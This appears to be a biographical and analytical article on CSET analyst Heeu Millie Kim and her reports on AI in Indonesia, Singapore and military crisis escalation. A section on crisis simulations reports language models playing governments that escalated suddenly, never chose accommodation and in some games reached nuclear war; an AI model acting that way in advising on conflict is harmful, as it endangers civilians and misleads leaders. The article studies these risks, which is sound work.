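# Heeu Millie Kim: Research at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

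## Education, the post at CSET and publications

Heeu Millie Kim is a former semester research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, D.C. She worked on CSET's CyberAI Project, which studies where artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity overlap. She co-wrote three CSET reports: one on AI in Indonesia, one on AI in Singapore, and one on how failures in AI systems could worsen a military crisis. She also co-wrote a short article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank.

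Analysts at places like CSET write mainly for officials, legislators and their staff. They read government strategies, investment records and technical papers, then recommend what a government, usually the American one, should do. When Kim's first report came out in August 2021, Washington already treated AI as part of its rivalry with China, and her publications cover two aspects of that rivalry. One is armed forces' desire for "decision advantage", the ability to make better and faster decisions than an adversary. The other is the position of Southeast Asian countries that accept money and technology from both powers and would rather not choose between them.

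Kim wrote all three reports with co-authors. There is no public account of who wrote which part, so the arguments can only be attributed to the named authors jointly.

### CSET and the CyberAI Project

Georgetown University's directory entry, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, dates CSET's founding to January 2019, about two and a half years before Kim's first report, and describes its analysis as nonpartisan. CSET says it provides "data-driven analysis on the security implications of emerging technologies" and divides its research into ten areas, including biotechnology, supply chains, workforce and CyberAI. Its current staff list, *Our Team*, reflects this emphasis on data, with data scientists, software engineers, a survey researcher and a translation manager alongside the policy analysts.

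The CyberAI Project has a wider remit than its name suggests. CSET's *CyberAI* sets out four subjects:

- the use of AI and machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) in cyber operations
- the ways in which such systems can fail
- the power of AI to amplify disinformation
- competition between states over cyber capabilities and AI

Kim's military report grows out of the work on failure, but it goes well beyond cyber operations to cover the decisions of political and military leaders. The Indonesia and Singapore reports fit best under competition between states, though both also deal with cybersecurity. The project is still running, and in September 2026 its researchers helped produce a study of ways to track the location of AI chips.

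### Training at Georgetown

Nearly everything public about Kim's education comes from three short profiles, each titled *Heeu Millie Kim*, from CSET, Georgetown University and Concordia, a nonprofit that brings together people from government and business. The profiles agree on the main points. Kim took an accelerated B.S./M.S. in Foreign Service at Georgetown. As an undergraduate she majored in International Politics and, according to CSET, minored in Mandarin Chinese with a focus on American foreign policy in the Asia-Pacific. For her master's she concentrated in Science, Technology, and International Affairs. She spent semesters in Beijing and Copenhagen, and speaks Korean and Mandarin.

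Kim's earlier research dealt with American policy towards East Asia. She did it for Georgetown's Asian Studies Program and for the Korea Chair of a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Concordia calls her a research assistant at CSIS and lists her fields as China policy, cybersecurity, nonproliferation and maritime transparency (making ships' activity visible, which matters most in disputed waters). That list does not include AI. Georgetown University's list has emerging technology in place of China policy and cybersecurity. On this evidence, Kim came to AI from the study of Asia and security, and her post at CSET is the first in her record with AI as its subject.

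Georgetown University and Concordia both describe Kim as a candidate for the master's degree, while CSET writes that she "received" the B.S./M.S. The simplest explanation is that CSET revised its profile later than the other two, after she had finished. None of the three gives her graduation year.

CSET's own profile of Kim mixes tenses. It lists her under alumni and describes her job in the past tense, but ends with three offices that she "currently" holds: student representative for the master's programme, secretary of the School of Foreign Service's Graduate Student Council, and board member of a student club for foreign affairs, science and technology. Someone probably updated the opening sentence when she left and overlooked the last one. The offices are good evidence that she was a graduate student around the time she worked at CSET, but they don't show what she does now.

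### The post at CSET

Kim's job title varies from one publication to the next. *Indonesia's AI Promise in Perspective* (Goode and Kim, 2021) lists both authors as research analysts. The article that followed, *Why Indonesia's Youth Hold the Key to its Tech Sector Progress* (Goode and Kim), lists Kayla Goode as a research analyst and Kim as a semester research analyst. *Examining Singapore's AI Progress* (Goode, Kim and Deng, March 2023) calls Kim a "former semester research analyst". Georgetown University shortens the title to research analyst, while CSET's profile gives it in full.

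The variation looks like shorthand rather than a change of job. The first two author notes are at most a couple of months apart, and CSET kept the longer title, "semester research analyst", which it has also used for students. CSET's *Aurora Johnson* profiles a semester research analyst on the CyberAI Project who was taking a master's degree in Georgetown's Security Studies Program, and *Lisa Oguike* profiles a third-year undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. The post was therefore open to undergraduates and to people from outside Georgetown, and "research analyst" in the Indonesia report does not imply a permanent staff position. The word "semester" suggests an appointment by the academic term, but CSET does not say how long one lasted or whether an analyst could renew it.

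Kim was working at CSET when the Indonesia report came out in August 2021, and she had left by March 2023. Georgetown University's profile presents the CSET work as her most recent job while she was still a master's candidate, which suggests that she left before she graduated. Her profiles don't give her start or end dates or explain how CSET recruited her.

### Publications and co-authors

The Indonesia report, which came first, runs to 34 pages before the endnotes and surveys the country's AI companies, its weaknesses and the investments China and the United States have made there. Goode, its other author, had previously built data visualisations as a consultant for the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, and holds a master's in security studies from Georgetown, according to CSET's *Kayla Goode*. Much of her other work for CSET is about AI education, including comparisons of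 how China and the United States teach it.

Goode and Kim's Council on Foreign Relations article is also about education. It draws on the Indonesia report but covers only the shortage of skilled workers. The article probably dates from between August and October 2021, because Goode and Kim refer to the Indonesia report as recent, and the newest-first list on Goode's CSET page places the article just below a catalogue of AI education programmes from October 2021.

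The Singapore report followed in March 2023, with Melissa Deng as a third author. Deng was a student research assistant on the CyberAI Project from autumn 2020 to May 2023 and had also worked as an editorial assistant at CSET, according to CSET's *Melissa Deng*. She was the only one of the three still at CSET when the report appeared, since Goode too signed it as a former research analyst. This is presumably why the one-page summary, CSET's *Examining Singapore’s AI Progress*, lists Deng's address as the contact.

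The two country reports appeared nineteen months apart, but the work on them may have overlapped. CSET numbered the Indonesia report 2021CA001 and the Singapore report 2021CA014. If the opening digits stand for the year in which CSET registered a project, the Singapore study also goes back to 2021, when Kim was in post. This is a guess, but it would explain how two people who had left came to be the first two authors. Work on the Singapore report continued until shortly before publication, since its endnotes cite web pages consulted in December 2022 and January 2023. Kim may have had little to do with those last revisions, which is one more reason not to credit or blame her for any particular figure.

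Other people also contributed to the country reports. Rebecca Gelles, now a machine learning engineer at CSET, compiled publication data for the Singapore study, and its patent counts come from CSET's Country Activity Tracker, an online tool that compares countries' AI research, patents and investment. Reviewers from outside CSET read the draft, among them Caitríona Heinl of the Azure Forum for Contemporary Security Strategy and Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation. The acknowledgments in both reports begin with John Bansemer. An undated National Cryptologic Foundation biography identifies him as director of the CyberAI Project and a retired Air Force lieutenant general with earlier posts at the National Security Agency and in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. In the Indonesia report, Goode and Kim describe themselves as "solely responsible" for its views and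 any errors.

CNBC cited the Singapore report in an article about the country's prospects as a global AI hub, according to CSET's notice *Google says Singapore has very high potential to be a global AI*.

The country reports collect facts about companies, rankings and agreements, while the military report, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, examines how a technical failure could widen a conflict. It also has a different co-author, Wyatt Hoffman, and CSET lists it on both his page and Kim's. Hoffman was a research fellow on the CyberAI Project and had previously worked at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on cyber strategy and the overlap of nuclear weapons and cybersecurity, according to CSET's *Wyatt Hoffman*. His other CSET publications deal with vulnerabilities in machine learning and the use of AI in cyber defence, and the military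 report extends that concern to the command of armed forces.

CSET's one-page *Summary of “Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage”* is undated, but Kim's CSET page lists the report directly above the Singapore study, and the other entries there run from newest to oldest. If the report follows that order, it appeared in March 2023 or later, at the end of her CSET work or after it. As with the Singapore study, we can infer little from the publication date about when she did the research.

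The four authors have degrees in foreign service, security studies, political science, war studies, and peace and conflict studies, and none of their official profiles mentions a degree in computer science. This is normal in policy research and does not count against the reports, but it means the authors' statements about how AI systems behave depend on the technical work they cite and the colleagues who advised them. This matters more for the military report, whose whole argument starts from the ways machine learning fails, than for a survey of startups and scholarships.

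### After CSET

These publications are the latest items in Kim's record. None of her three profiles names an employer after CSET, and CSET's current staff list includes neither her nor any of her co-authors. Concordia lists her under "People - Staff" but describes no job she did there and does not mention CSET. Its text calls her a master's candidate formerly at CSIS, so it may predate her post at CSET.

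In their profiles of Kim, Georgetown University reports that she hoped to work in public service and diplomacy, and Concordia writes that she "aspires to join the Foreign Service", the corps of American career diplomats. Neither statement shows that she joined. Her Master of Science in Foreign Service is an academic qualification and does not make her a diplomat. The co-author with a documented position at the State Department is Hoffman, who went there as an emerging technology policy fellow under a CSET scheme.

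## How AI failures could escalate a military crisis

The dilemma at the center of Hoffman and Kim's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* is that relying on AI could reduce leaders' uncertainty but would also add a new source of it. AI could help leaders judge conditions on the battlefield, what an adversary intends and can do, and whether their own forces could withstand an attack. But an AI system can fail in ways its makers did not foresee, and nobody can predict how often it will fail or how much damage will follow. In CSET's executive summary, Hoffman and Kim write that strategists in both the United States and China see AI's potential to reduce uncertainty. In a crisis between the two countries, each side would therefore have to worry about failures in the other's AI systems as well as its own.

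Hoffman and Kim accept that AI can help commanders. They ask what happens when an AI system has a technical fault during a crisis, when leaders are short of time and fear that the enemy will strike first.

### Why fixing one weakness can worsen another

A machine learning system will use any pattern in its data that improves its predictions, including a misleading one. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The classifier works well but fails when a picture shows a husky in snow, or when an opponent deliberately adds a snow-like pattern.

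Developers can repair the classifier by training it to ignore snow, but it then gets more ordinary pictures wrong, because snow was a useful clue. Hoffman calls this the accuracy-robustness trade-off, where robustness means resistance to deception. Similarly, training an antivirus system to catch disguised malware can make it worse at catching ordinary malware. A repair can also make a system vulnerable to a different deception. In 2020 a group of researchers defeated 13 defences that other researchers had presented at leading conferences.

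An opponent who can keep trying can probably beat even a system that rarely fails. A footnote in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) cites an industry scientist's estimate that an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99% chance of beating a detector that stops 99% of attempts. If each try is independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993. This figure is a poor guide to weapons and warning systems, because they usually don't face the constant probing that cyber defences do. Their operators instead see few real attacks from which to learn.

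### From a fault to a wider conflict

An AI failure can escalate a crisis only once someone responds to it. Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance* divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. Governments still have a choice at the response stage, and Hoffman and Kim's three pathways differ mainly in what leaders know, or think they know, when they make that choice.

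Accidental escalation begins with an operation that goes further than anyone planned. Hoffman and Kim include both attacks that use AI and attacks on an adversary's AI. Hoffman had earlier described how this could happen in cyber operations. An attacker might give malware more autonomy so that it doesn't have to contact an outside server, because defenders could notice the traffic. With nobody controlling it, the malware might then spread beyond the target network. An attacker might also sabotage the software protecting a rival's infrastructure, intending only to make a later attack possible, and accidentally let in a third party. The victim may retaliate for damage the attacker never ordered, because it can see the damage but not what the attacker intended.

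CSET's *AI Accidents* (July 2021) describes a physical version of the same chain. In its scenario, a missile defence system mistakes glare for a series of launches and fires interceptors. China's early-warning radar detects them, and Chinese commanders, who believe they are under attack, order a strike. Real accidents have so far ended better. *Time to Act* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the Indian BrahMos missile that landed in Pakistan in March 2022. India called it an accident, nobody died, and the feared retaliation did not come. AI had no reported part in the incident, but it shows that an accident alone is not enough to cause escalation.

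In inadvertent escalation, leaders act deliberately but on bad information. Hoffman and Kim name three sources of it: insecure systems, which an enemy can feed false data; inadequately trained systems; and systems applied to the wrong kind of problem. Software that counts aircraft well, for example, cannot determine why the aircraft are moving. If staff present its output as evidence of intent, leaders may order a mobilisation that they consider defensive but the other side takes for preparation to attack. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this more likely. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* links that bias directly to inadvertent escalation.

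Deliberate escalation could occur without a malfunction. Technicians might discover that someone has compromised an AI system on which important forces depend. They can't quickly tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack, or whether the intruder found a flaw that would defeat the system. Hoffman pointed out that a months-old intrusion can look like an imminent attack if it is discovered during a crisis. Because retraining the system takes time, leaders who expect war anyway may decide to use their forces while they still can. This is the most speculative of the pathways, since, as Hoffman acknowledged, real cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response.

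### What an alarm is worth

A short calculation shows how a good warning system can still supply bad information. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Hoffman and Kim. Suppose that a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods, and that an attack occurs in one period in 1,000. In 100,000 periods there would be:

- 100 attacks, of which the system detects 99
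- 99,900 quiet periods, in which it gives 999 false alarms

That makes 1,098 alarms, of which only 99 are real, so an alarm means an attack about 9% of the time. A leader who has heard that the system is "99% accurate" could easily assume that an attack is almost certain when the alarm sounds.

Cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.1% of quiet periods, would raise the chance that an alarm signals a real attack to about 50%. But this is usually done by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm, which makes the system miss more real attacks. Adding a second system with the same error rates helps more. If both give an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to about 91%, but only if the two systems' errors are independent. If they share training data or a sensor feed, the second will often repeat the first one's error, so its agreement is much weaker evidence of an attack.

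The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. If a crisis raises that likelihood to one period in 20, an alarm from the original system would be real about 84% of the time. So leaders cannot interpret the alarm without judging the adversary's intentions, and the system's error rates don't help them do that. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles.

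### What a military can do about its own systems

Hoffman and Kim want armed forces to design both AI systems and the decision processes that depend on them so that failures are rarer and do less harm, but they do not expect engineers to remove these risks. They propose three kinds of internal safeguard, as well as international assurances and restraint in offensive operations.

The most technical safeguard is a set of required properties for each mission, such as measures of confidence and ways to detect that someone has compromised the system. Measures of confidence should help against inadvertent escalation, because leaders can see when the system's output is uncertain. They help least against deception, since a classifier that relies on snow can confidently misidentify a husky in snow. Deliberate escalation begins when leaders discover a compromise, so better detection could create more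 occasions for it, some of them false alarms. Detection calms a crisis only if commanders have a backup, which may matter more than the detector. Hoffman had recommended diverse and redundant systems, including tools without machine learning, for cyber defence.

Hoffman and Kim would also limit the questions that AI may answer. Militaries would use it for narrow problems that suit it, leave people to interpret an adversary's intent, and consider excluding AI from some areas altogether. This is probably their strongest proposal against inadvertent escalation, since it works even when nobody knows that the software is wrong. But the limit is hard to maintain in practice, because labeling a troop movement "attack preparation" already involves a judgment about intent. It also does little about accidental escalation unless the excluded areas include some offensive operations, and it cannot bind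 the other side. In February 2026, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* described the Chinese military's interest in using AI to process huge volumes of public data for strategic decisions.

The last safeguard is to have senior decision-makers help develop and test the systems they will use, and learn how those systems fail. A leader who has watched a warning system give ten false alarms for every real one is less likely to act on its next alarm, and one who has practised losing a system may panic less on learning of an intrusion. But no leader can sit through every relevant test. CNAS (2026) notes that large neural networks, the technology behind many of the most capable systems, are prohibitively difficult to predict across varied situations. Successful tests might even make leaders overconfident.

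Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support systems. These programs, which analyse intelligence or recommend actions while a person formally decides, are the kind of software that matters most for inadvertent escalation.

In April 2025, CSET returned to the subject with *AI for Military Decision-Making*, by Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and two colleagues. The paper recommends practical precautions for commanders who run campaigns, a level below the national leaders who decide on war. It focuses on the scope of a system, the quality of its data, and human and organisational bias, which are close to Hoffman and Kim's concerns about misapplied and badly trained systems. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both papers come from CSET and rely on analysis rather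 than experiments.

### Crisis simulations with language models

In the experiments, language models, the technology behind chatbots, acted as governments in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which cites Hoffman and Kim, adapted a wargame by Rivera and colleagues. Eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, choose from 27 actions over 14 days. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Rivera and colleagues had tested five models and found all prone to sudden escalation.

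Elbaum and Panter wanted to know whether an ordinary user could prevent this. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran the game ten times under each condition. With default settings the average escalation score was 6.37 per nation. Three changes lowered it by very different amounts:

- adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation: 8%
- reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero: 48%, to 3.33
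- instructing the model to write out de-escalation strategies before acting: 57%, to 2.76

The last change also eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested only one model and the game does not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A low score could reflect prudence or a nation's failure to defend itself. The result also gives Hoffman and Kim some support. If an instruction of fewer than 50 words can more than halve the aggression in a model's advice, a leader who doesn't know what instructions the staff gave the model can't tell how much weight the advice deserves.

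The choice of model also matters. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios and found wide differences between them. The answers were most aggressive when a model played the United States or the United Kingdom.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between the larger models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose accommodation, withdrawal or surrender. Three games ended in strategic nuclear war, one because a model chose it and two because a mechanism that simulates accidents escalated an already extreme action. GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game without a deadline, but under a deadline it became aggressive and won most of its games.

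Payne found that the side more willing to escalate gained leverage, so escalation was often good strategy within the game rather than a malfunction. The simulations also leave out the human leaders at the centre of Hoffman and Kim's argument, who receive information from AI and then decide for themselves. The games are best used as evidence for keeping certain questions away from AI. They provide little evidence of how likely any of the three pathways is.

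### The Minab school strike

American forces in the 2026 war with Iran used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. By early 2026, every American combatant command had licences for Maven.

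On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

The cause of the strike on the Iranian school is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the site as a target, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, repeats these findings, but its headline mentions only AI. The retired general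 David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, Maven's supplier, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. These accounts are compatible, since a person can approve a target that software recommended on the basis of old data. It is still unknown whether a slower, human process would have caught the mistake.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the Minab strike closely matches the first half of inadvertent escalation, in which a trusted system passes on bad information and a person acts on it. But the war had already begun, and none of these accounts shows that the strike widened it. It was a targeting error with terrible consequences rather than an escalation. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, also concerns civilian harm, and finds no evidence that early use of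 Maven in Somalia reduced it.

A targeting error can cause an international crisis if the strike hits the wrong country's people or property. NATO caused one without modern AI in 1999, when it mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Faster targeting could make such errors more frequent simply by increasing the number of strikes.

After Minab, the American command responsible for the Middle East tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Like the second warning system in the calculation above, this added check helps only if it doesn't share the original source of error. A check that draws on the same outdated records would probably approve the same school as a target.

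### Could AI make crises safer?

People also make bad military decisions without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Napoleon's invasion of Russia, Gallipoli and the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, and argue that decision-support software could improve planning well beyond targeting. Software that does staff work in minutes could also give leaders more time to think. Elbaum and Panter add that language models can process more data than people and simulate a crisis many times.

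AI might also help governments bargain. Wars can start because two governments disagree about who would win or how much the other would endure. Better analysis from AI might bring their estimates closer together and help them reach a settlement without fighting. But each government would have to trust its own analysis and understand how the other produces its analysis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that gaps in intelligence about an adversary's algorithms can make escalation more likely. Elbaum and Panter themselves point out that AI's supposed strengths of speed and lack of emotion can be weaknesses when a crisis requires empathy or delay.

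Horowitz (2026) challenges Hoffman and Kim most directly, arguing that the psychology of leaders and the habits of military organisations matter more than the technology. Armed forces have their own reasons to be careful with systems they do not trust. Horowitz expects nuclear-armed states to be less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack (their second-strike capability).

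This is a good reason not to treat escalation as the natural result of adopting AI. In Horowitz's argument, states are cautious because they are confident that their forces would survive. In Hoffman and Kim's account of deliberate escalation, a state loses that confidence when it discovers that a system has been compromised. The danger would then be greatest for a state that felt secure enough to rely on AI and found out during a crisis that an enemy had compromised the system.

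## What the reports found about AI in Indonesia and Singapore

Kim's two country studies, on Indonesia (Goode and Kim) and Singapore (Goode and colleagues), deal almost entirely with civilian AI. They assess the companies, investment, research, skilled workers, infrastructure and rules that each country's AI activity depends on.

The reports rely on published material, mostly national strategies, news reports, and other organisations' surveys and rankings. They also use CSET's data on Singapore's papers and patents, and a total of the funding of Indonesia's largest startups, which the authors calculated from Crunchbase, a database of company investments. Anyone can check this work, but it covers government announcements and company spending better than results. Goode and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that they found few government progress reports and could not tell whether Singapore's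 training schemes worked or whether companies followed its ethical guidelines.

### Indonesia's size and its weaknesses

In August 2020 Indonesia became the second ASEAN member, after Singapore, to publish a national AI strategy. Goode and Kim considered Indonesia promising largely because of its size. It had nearly 200 million internet users, and its internet economy was worth $44 billion in 2020, more than those of Thailand, Vietnam and Malaysia combined. In a 2018 survey, 24.6% of Indonesian organisations had adopted AI, the highest rate in the region. By the OECD's count, Indonesian researchers published 38,204 AI papers in five years, the most of any ASEAN country, compared with 51,639 from South Korea.

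In June 2021, only 99 of Indonesia's more than 2,100 startups focused on AI. The country's best-known technology companies sell other services and use AI to run them. Gojek, which offers rides, deliveries and payments, uses machine learning to spot fake orders and set prices. Goode and Kim include such companies in their account of the AI sector, which makes sense for judging who employs AI engineers but makes the sector look much larger than those 99 startups.

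One weakness is internet access. Indonesia has some 6,000 inhabited islands, and about 76% of its population had access. An index from The Economist ranked the country 57th of 100 for how available, affordable and usable its internet was. Goode and Kim also blame poorly run state companies, which dominate infrastructure projects. They put the debt of state-owned construction companies at more than $11 trillion, which can't be right because it is about ten times Indonesia's annual GDP.

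Cyberattacks were another problem. In 2019 Indonesia had the highest rate of malware in the Asia-Pacific, about double the regional average, and in March 2020 thieves took data from 91 million accounts at the online marketplace Tokopedia. Attackers can also compromise AI systems by tampering with their training data. Indonesia's data protection bill had stalled, partly because officials disagreed about whether a ministry or an independent body should enforce it.

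### Is talent the main constraint?

In the CSET report, Goode and Kim call infrastructure "arguably the starting point", because better networks would also help with education and security. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, they put talent first, arguing that Indonesia cannot become an AI power without it. In 2018, only 9.3% of Indonesians over 25 had a bachelor's degree. In 2020, the Global Innovation Index ranked the country 125th of 131 for "knowledge workers", people who use analytical knowledge to develop products.

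They also argue that foreign training schemes are too small. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, agreed in October 2020 to train 100,000 Indonesians in cloud computing, AI and 5G. A World Bank estimate in the CSET report's endnotes puts the country's shortage of skilled and semi-skilled technology workers at about nine million by 2030, so Huawei's programme would cover roughly 1% of it.

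The degree figure is weaker evidence of a talent shortage than it looks. The CSET report calls it the lowest among ASEAN nations, but the later article makes the narrower claim that it is the lowest among "polled" ASEAN states. Indonesia also has around 150 million people over 25, so 9.3% is still some 14 million graduates, more than twice Singapore's population. An AI industry needs a fairly small number of very good engineers. Indonesian startups were already poaching one another's staff, which is better evidence that the country lacked such engineers.

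Indonesia led Southeast Asia in AI papers but came close to last in the world for knowledge workers, which is also odd. Perhaps many of the papers were of modest quality, or the people who wrote them stayed in universities. In either case, the number of papers would be a poor guide to what Indonesian companies could build.

### Chinese and American involvement in Indonesia

Goode and Kim report that Chinese investment made up 95% of the money invested in Indonesian startups in 2017. Their source is a study published that September, so the figure cannot cover the full year, and a few very large deals can dominate such a total. China's presence was still substantial. Tencent led a $1.5 billion funding round for Gojek in 2018, and in January 2021 China and Indonesia signed a cybersecurity agreement, China's first with a foreign country. More than 15,000 Indonesians were studying in China, compared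 with roughly 8,000 in the United States.

American involvement came mainly from companies. Google took a 6.9% stake in Gojek, and Amazon planned to spend nearly $3 billion on three data centres in West Java. The State Department's contribution included $15 million in scholarships for research exchanges.

Goode and Kim worry that Chinese investment will bring Chinese censorship and surveillance practices. Their best evidence is that ByteDance bought a majority stake in a popular Indonesian news app with eight million monthly users and filtered out stories critical of the Chinese government. ByteDance controlled that app, but Ant Group, part of Alibaba, held only a minority stake in the online marketplace Bukalapak, and minority stakes generally bring little influence, according to one of the report's own endnotes. Public opinion was another obstacle for Beijing. The share of Indonesians with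 a favourable view of China fell from 66% in 2014 to 36% in 2019, according to the Pew Research Center.

### Singapore's patents, rules and workers

Singapore's government led the development of its AI sector. In 2019, it published the region's first national AI strategy and cut the time to get an AI patent from between two and four years to less than six months. Alibaba got a patent in three months. In CSET's data, Singapore ranked 12th in the world for AI patent applications, with 661, and fifth for growth in patents between 2017 and 2020, at 214%.

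Goode and colleagues take these numbers as a sign that the faster process was already helping. This is hard to establish because the programme began in April 2019, about halfway through the growth period. Fast approval also attracts foreign applicants. According to an endnote, the joint top recipients were two companies of the Chinese ride-hailing group DiDi, with 17 patents each. So the patent count partly measures where companies want legal protection, which may not be where they do their research.

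The Model AI Governance Framework, first published in January 2019, is Singapore's guide for private companies that use AI. Under it, companies should be able to explain their systems' decisions, treat people fairly and tell customers how AI affects them. They should also decide how closely a person supervises each use:

- in the loop: a person makes the decision, with advice from the system
- over the loop: a person monitors the system and can step in
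- out of the loop: the system acts without human oversight

Goode and colleagues compare Singapore's framework with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and find a great deal of overlap. The main difference is that Singapore's framework has no section on data privacy and does not address the use of AI for surveillance. It is also voluntary, so companies can ignore it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the two governments described their aims in similar terms, but it tells us little about how companies behave.

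Like Indonesia, Singapore was short of workers. It produced about 2,800 graduates a year in information and communications technology, but expected to need another 60,000 technology workers through 2024. At that rate, 14,000 people would graduate from 2020 to 2024, less than a quarter of the demand. Foreign recruits and people changing careers could fill some of the gap, but the government's AI apprenticeship took only 25 to 35 people every nine months.

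Goode and colleagues found little sign that Singapore wanted AI for military purposes. The national strategy's five projects cover transport and logistics, smart cities, healthcare, education, and public safety. The finding reasonably describes the civilian strategy, but it is weaker evidence about the armed forces, which have less reason to publish their plans.

### Research with China and the United States

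Singapore's AI researchers worked with colleagues in mainland China far more often than with colleagues in the United States. Of 28,838 AI papers from Singapore between 2010 and December 2022, 9,834 (34%) had a co-author from mainland China and 5,421 (19%) had one from the United States. A paper with authors from all three countries counts towards both figures, so they cannot be added together. Co-authorship alone does not show what technology or knowledge passed between the researchers.

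The funding data are less reliable. Goode and colleagues credit Singapore's Ministry of Education with funding 4,396 papers. On the next page they name the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a government body, as the top funder of Singaporean AI research, also with 4,396. The totals could be identical, but then the two funders would be tied for first place, so it is more likely that someone copied a number into the wrong sentence. The claim that the Chinese foundation was the top funder is unreliable until someone checks the underlying data. The co-authorship figures don't depend on this claim.

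In a smaller error, the executive summary gives 877,650 as the number of Singaporean articles that other researchers cited, which is about 30 times the number of papers. The main text correctly describes it as the number of citations.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Indonesia was far ahead of Singapore on some measures and far behind on others:

| Measure | Indonesia | Singapore |
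|---|---|---|
| Surveyed organisations using AI, 2018 | 24.6% | 9.9% |
| AI investment per head, 2019 | $0.20 | $68 |
| AI investment in total, 2019 (calculated from population) | about $54 million | about $390 million |
| AI papers (different databases) | 38,204 in five years | 28,838 in thirteen years |

The adoption figures come from the market research company IDC. BusinessWorld's *Artificial intelligence adoption in the region rising* reports that IDC had 146 respondents across Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If IDC divided them evenly, it questioned about 36 organisations in each country. Indonesia's 24.6% would then be nine organisations and Singapore's 9.9% would be three or four. Even with random samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points, more than the 14.7-point gap between the two countries, so the survey can't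 establish that Indonesia was ahead.

IDC released its results jointly with SAS, a company that sells analytics software, according to IT Sideways (2018). SAS had an interest in showing that AI was spreading, though that is no reason to dismiss the survey. Computer Weekly's *Indonesia leads ASEAN region in AI adoption* attributes Indonesia's lead to digital companies such as Gojek. But 59% of the Indonesian respondents had no plan to adopt AI within five years, which was also the highest share in the region, according to Rizal's *Kalahkan Singapura Indonesia Terbesar Adopsi Teknologi AI di ASEAN*. Goode and Kim mention Indonesia's lead in adoption but not this figure.

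The investment figures, from the consulting firm Kearney, have a different bias, because dividing by population favours a small, rich city-state. Singapore's investment was 340 times Indonesia's per head, but only about seven times as large in total. The figures also depend on what counts as AI. Gojek's $1.5 billion round in 2018 was nearly 30 times the $54 million that Kearney's figure implies for all of Indonesia in 2019, so Kearney must have used a much narrower definition than Goode and Kim did.

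Kearney expected AI to add $366 billion to Indonesia's GDP by 2030, the largest dollar gain in Southeast Asia, and 18% to Singapore's, the largest percentage gain. Each study cites the figure that ranks the country it covers first.

### Did Singapore spend 18 times as much as the United States?

In their Singapore study, Goode and colleagues claim that the government's spending on AI research, as a share of GDP, was 18 times the American level. They add a new commitment of $129.9 million to an earlier one of $360.9 million, for a total of $490.8 million. They give American federal spending in 2021 as "a little over $1.5 million".

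The American figure should be in billions. In 2021 Singapore's GDP was about $424 billion and that of the United States about $23.3 trillion, so the sum runs:

- Singapore: $490.8 million ÷ $424 billion = 0.116% of GDP
- United States: $1.5 billion ÷ $23.3 trillion = 0.0064% of GDP
- 0.116 ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 18

With $1.5 million, the answer would be about 18,000. A more serious problem is that the calculation gives 18 only if Singapore spent its entire budget in one year. The budget comes from RIE2025, Singapore's national research plan for 2021 to 2025. Spread evenly over five years, $490.8 million is about $98 million a year, or 0.023% of GDP, which is 3.6 times the American level.

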